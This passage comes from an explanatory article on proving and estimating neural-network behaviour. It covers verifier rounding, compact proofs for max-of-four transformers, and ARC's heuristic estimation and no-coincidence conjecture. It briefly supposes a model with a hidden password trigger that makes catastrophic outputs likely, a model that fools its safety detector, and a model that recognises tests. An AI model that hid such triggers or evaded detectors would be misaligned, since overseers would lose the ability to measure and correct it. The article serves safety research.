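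Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while the network runs with rounded ones. Its output can therefore depend on the software and the chip, as with language models at temperature zero. For this reason, the organisers fixed the software version and checked each counterexample by running the network. If an output missed the required limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample did not count as evidence against another tool's proof. A proof still holds under rounding if its bound leaves a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

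### Guaranteed safe AI and the problem of specifying the world

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues want to prove much more ambitious claims. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose that a verifier produce a certificate that others can check, showing that an AI system meets a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability instead of an absolute proof.

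The case for proving properties of individual networks is that tests reveal little about very rare failures or unfamiliar inputs. A proof can cover situations that nobody has tried, including ones in which an uncooperative system might stop behaving well.

Critics reply that the hard part is specifying the world, not proving facts about the program. One small example is a benchmark from the competition in which a network controls a quadrotor drone and the verifier has to prove that the flight is stable. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, 68 of them with a proof. But the drone in these proofs is a small neural network that the benchmark's designers trained to approximate the physics of flight. The proofs do not cover any difference between this approximation and a real drone.

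Language is harder still. The sentence classifiers in the table are meant for tasks such as recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. To specify "every sentence with this meaning", the designers generated rewordings of a sentence, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the lists. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may lie outside it, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

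The critics' reply is convincing for a claim such as "this system will not harm anyone", but less so for narrow claims. The capping step needs no model of the world. A model can also allow a range of values for an uncertain quantity, so that a proof holds for every drone whose weight is within that range. AI systems that write verifiers may greatly reduce the work of producing proofs, as Vibecheck suggests, but they would not make the specification more accurate.

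### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Most of the competition's properties concern a small region of inputs, such as slight changes to one picture. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. They note that earlier work used automated theorem proving mainly for local properties like these. Their approach is closer to interactive theorem proving, in which a person supplies the main ideas of the proof.

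Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. The models' average accuracy is 99.92 per cent.

The models' weights show that the attention head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input 12, 49, 30, 50, the 50 gets roughly 77 per cent of the attention, so it has the most influence on the output.

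They used this explanation to construct proofs. Because attention takes a weighted average, a model that gives correct answers on certain simpler inputs must also give correct answers on mixtures of them. For example, checking inputs such as 12, 12, 50, 20 and 33, 33, 50, 20 can show that the model handles 12, 33, 50, 20. The proof therefore needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the least favourable order. Even shorter proofs examine parts of the model separately and assume the worst for each, instead of going through all combinations of three numbers.

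They tried 102 proof strategies in total. The table gives the average results for four of them, with proof length measured in arithmetic operations.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Examine parts of the model separately | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
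| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter loses 25 more. The averaging trick reduces the loss from assuming the worst case for each part of the model separately. Suppose one part contributes 0 points when the last number is small and 10 when it is large, and another part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but the two worst cases add up to 0. The trick moves the predictable part of one contribution into the other before looking for the worst case, which gives the correct total of 10 in this example.

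For proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter when the explanation described the model more accurately, so researchers can also use the method to grade explanations. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this work, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any causal explanation of a network, however researchers found it. This may help with the problem that unrestricted maps can match almost any algorithm to a network. If a map does the computation itself, the proof has to include an analysis of the map, so it is unlikely to be short.

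### Why small unexplained errors accumulate

The explanation leaves some things out, and the proof has to account for all of them. In these models, the attention from one number to another depends on a product of four matrices. The product's largest component, which represents the size of the numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so calculating the whole product and keeping only that component introduces little error.

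Calculating the product takes a lot of computation, though, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying them. Each simplification introduces a small error, and the proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so it gave no useful guarantee of accuracy.

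A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that every matrix multiplication adds up 32 small errors of equal size. If their signs are random, the sum is typically √32, or about 5.7, times the size of one error. If all the signs agree, it is 32 times that size. After three multiplications, the worst case is about 180 times the typical one, and a deep network has many more than three. To exclude the worst case, a proof needs a reason why the errors do not all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no such reason is short enough for people to understand. They suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and aiming for estimates that are right in typical cases.

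### Estimates that can be wrong

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, develops such estimates. In 2022 its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described the principle behind them, which is to treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection. They call this the presumption of independence.

ARC's review of its 2025 progress, *Competing with sampling*, gives the example of a logic circuit that outputs 1 if two conditions hold: *a* and *b* are both 1, and *b* and *c* are both 1. With random inputs, each condition holds with probability 1/4. If we presume that the conditions are independent, we estimate that the circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, because both conditions depend on *b*. A mistake invalidates a proof, but a heuristic estimate like this one can be corrected when someone notices the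 shared input.

ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of this word, but the main rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by an ARC researcher, illustrates the rule with the problem of finding the average of a set of values. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

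Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with the value +1 and 480 with −1. Sampling would estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that both values are equally likely and that different numbers are independent. Under that assumption, the 1,000 checks give no information about the other numbers, so the estimated average over all 2³⁰ numbers is 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero. If the values do behave like coin tosses, the true average is probably within about 0.0001 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better. Mathematicians have proved that the values balance out in the long run. The independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved.

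The rule matters for safety because it prevents an estimator from generalising from tests that a system may have recognised.

### Coincidences and explanations

The presumption of independence could be badly wrong. ARC's answer is the no-coincidence principle: if something happens that a reasonable heuristic estimate makes extremely unlikely, there must be a structural reason for it. For example, a random circuit with reversible steps should almost never return every input unchanged. If one does, we would expect an explanation, perhaps that its second half undoes the first.

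Neyman turned this into a formal conjecture in 2025, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Take reversible circuits with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. The unlikely property is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each gives such an output with a probability of about 1/1,000. We would expect about 1,000 cases, so a circuit with none at all would be an astonishing coincidence. The conjecture states that there is a fast checking algorithm such that

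- for every circuit with the property, some reasonably short explanation convinces the checker, and
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no explanation does.

The checker does not have to require a proof, because it may be wrong about the remaining 1 per cent. The conjecture is still open.

For neural networks, ARC compares its estimates with random sampling. One can estimate a network's average output by running it on *N* random inputs, and the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well. Under this conjecture, every architecture would have an estimator, and every setting of the weights would have an explanation at most roughly as long as the weights. Given this explanation, the estimator would be at least as accurate as sampling with *N* inputs and take no more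 time, apart from a constant factor, for every *N*.

So far, nothing prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer. ARC therefore divides the input into a context and a remainder, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. There are too many contexts for a short explanation to list the answer for each. ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which may be as large and complicated as the network.

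### Three conditions and 10¹⁸ samples

Although the principle only requires matching sampling, ARC hopes to do much better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose that a detector classifies an AI model's output as catastrophic if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

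Finding a single catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million inputs, or roughly three million for all three. These estimates would be crude, because a million inputs contain only one case of each condition on average. Seeing about 100 cases of each would take 300 million inputs, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

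The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. Suppose all three hold whenever the input contains a certain password, and one input in a million contains it. Each condition would have the same frequency as before, but the probability of a catastrophe would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. By the no-coincidence principle, the model's weights must contain a reason for this connection, and a good explanation would include it. An incomplete explanation could therefore make a dangerous model look extremely safe. The estimate also depends on the detector, which a capable model might fool. This is ARC's version of the problem of specifying the world, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the question of what models should be aligned to as the most neglected part of the agenda.

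### Why undecidability does not rule this out

ARC also applies the principle to a universal Turing machine, provided every program stops after a million steps. With this limit, exhaustive search over inputs of a given length is possible in principle, so the undecidability proofs do not apply. Rice's theorem also rules out only procedures that are always right, and an estimator only has to be accurate enough on average. An estimator can give an estimate for a program whose behaviour it cannot determine, and revise it later.

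An estimator for such time-limited programs would work for every architecture, because one can write any network as a program only slightly longer than its weights. The extra length depends on the architecture. This proposal is the most ambitious reply so far to the participant who doubted in 2022 that anyone could say something useful about a model as general as a Turing machine. But it is a conjecture, and nobody has built the estimator.

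Cryptography poses the more serious theoretical obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights hid an algorithm in this way, a short explanation might exist but be infeasible to find. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. It hopes this would take about as much computation as the training itself, roughly doubling the total.

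### Results and obstacles in 2026

ARC's clearest success so far concerns plain feed-forward networks, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output on normally distributed inputs without running the network. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out the averages, variances and correlations of the numbers in each layer from those in the layer before. If there is time, it also calculates and uses statistics that involve three or more of these numbers. The calculation resembles the one for Gaussian limits, but it treats the weights as known and only the inputs as random.

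ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, such as estimating what share of possible assignments solves a random logic puzzle. ARC has also announced a public contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

These problems all lack the structure that training creates. ARC compares its goal to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the "base case" and trained networks are the much harder next step. That step is hard even for the small models in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. For one with only 432, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling with a mechanistic estimate. *Low probability estimation* reports earlier experiments on rare outputs in which methods that use a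 network's internals beat naive sampling, but the team has since turned to theoretical work on simpler models.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that its author knows of no non-trivial problem in which researchers fully understand how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Random recurrent networks are also unsolved, because reusing the same weights lets them develop much more structure by chance than feed-forward networks can.

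Real inputs are a further problem, because no calculation can show how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn this from samples. It reasons that training may have shaped a model to look good to people, but that nothing has shaped the inputs to fool anyone, except where somebody has deliberately poisoned the data.

### One procedure, many networks

Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines a calculation that turns a model's weights into a number with a mathematical argument that, for every model of the same architecture, this number is at most the true accuracy. The argument is a general theorem, like the one about the capping step, so it needs to be proved only once. Gross and colleagues could therefore apply their strategies to all 151 models, and they tested the approach on another 604 that take a different number of inputs.

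α,β-CROWN goes further, since it accepts convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks as long as it has a way to bound each operation they use. For a new architecture, its developers would need to add bounds only for the operations that are new. ARC hopes for a single estimator for all architectures, with a different explanation for each network. A procedure can thus be general even though each proof or estimate it produces concerns just one network, and developers would have to run it again whenever they changed the weights.
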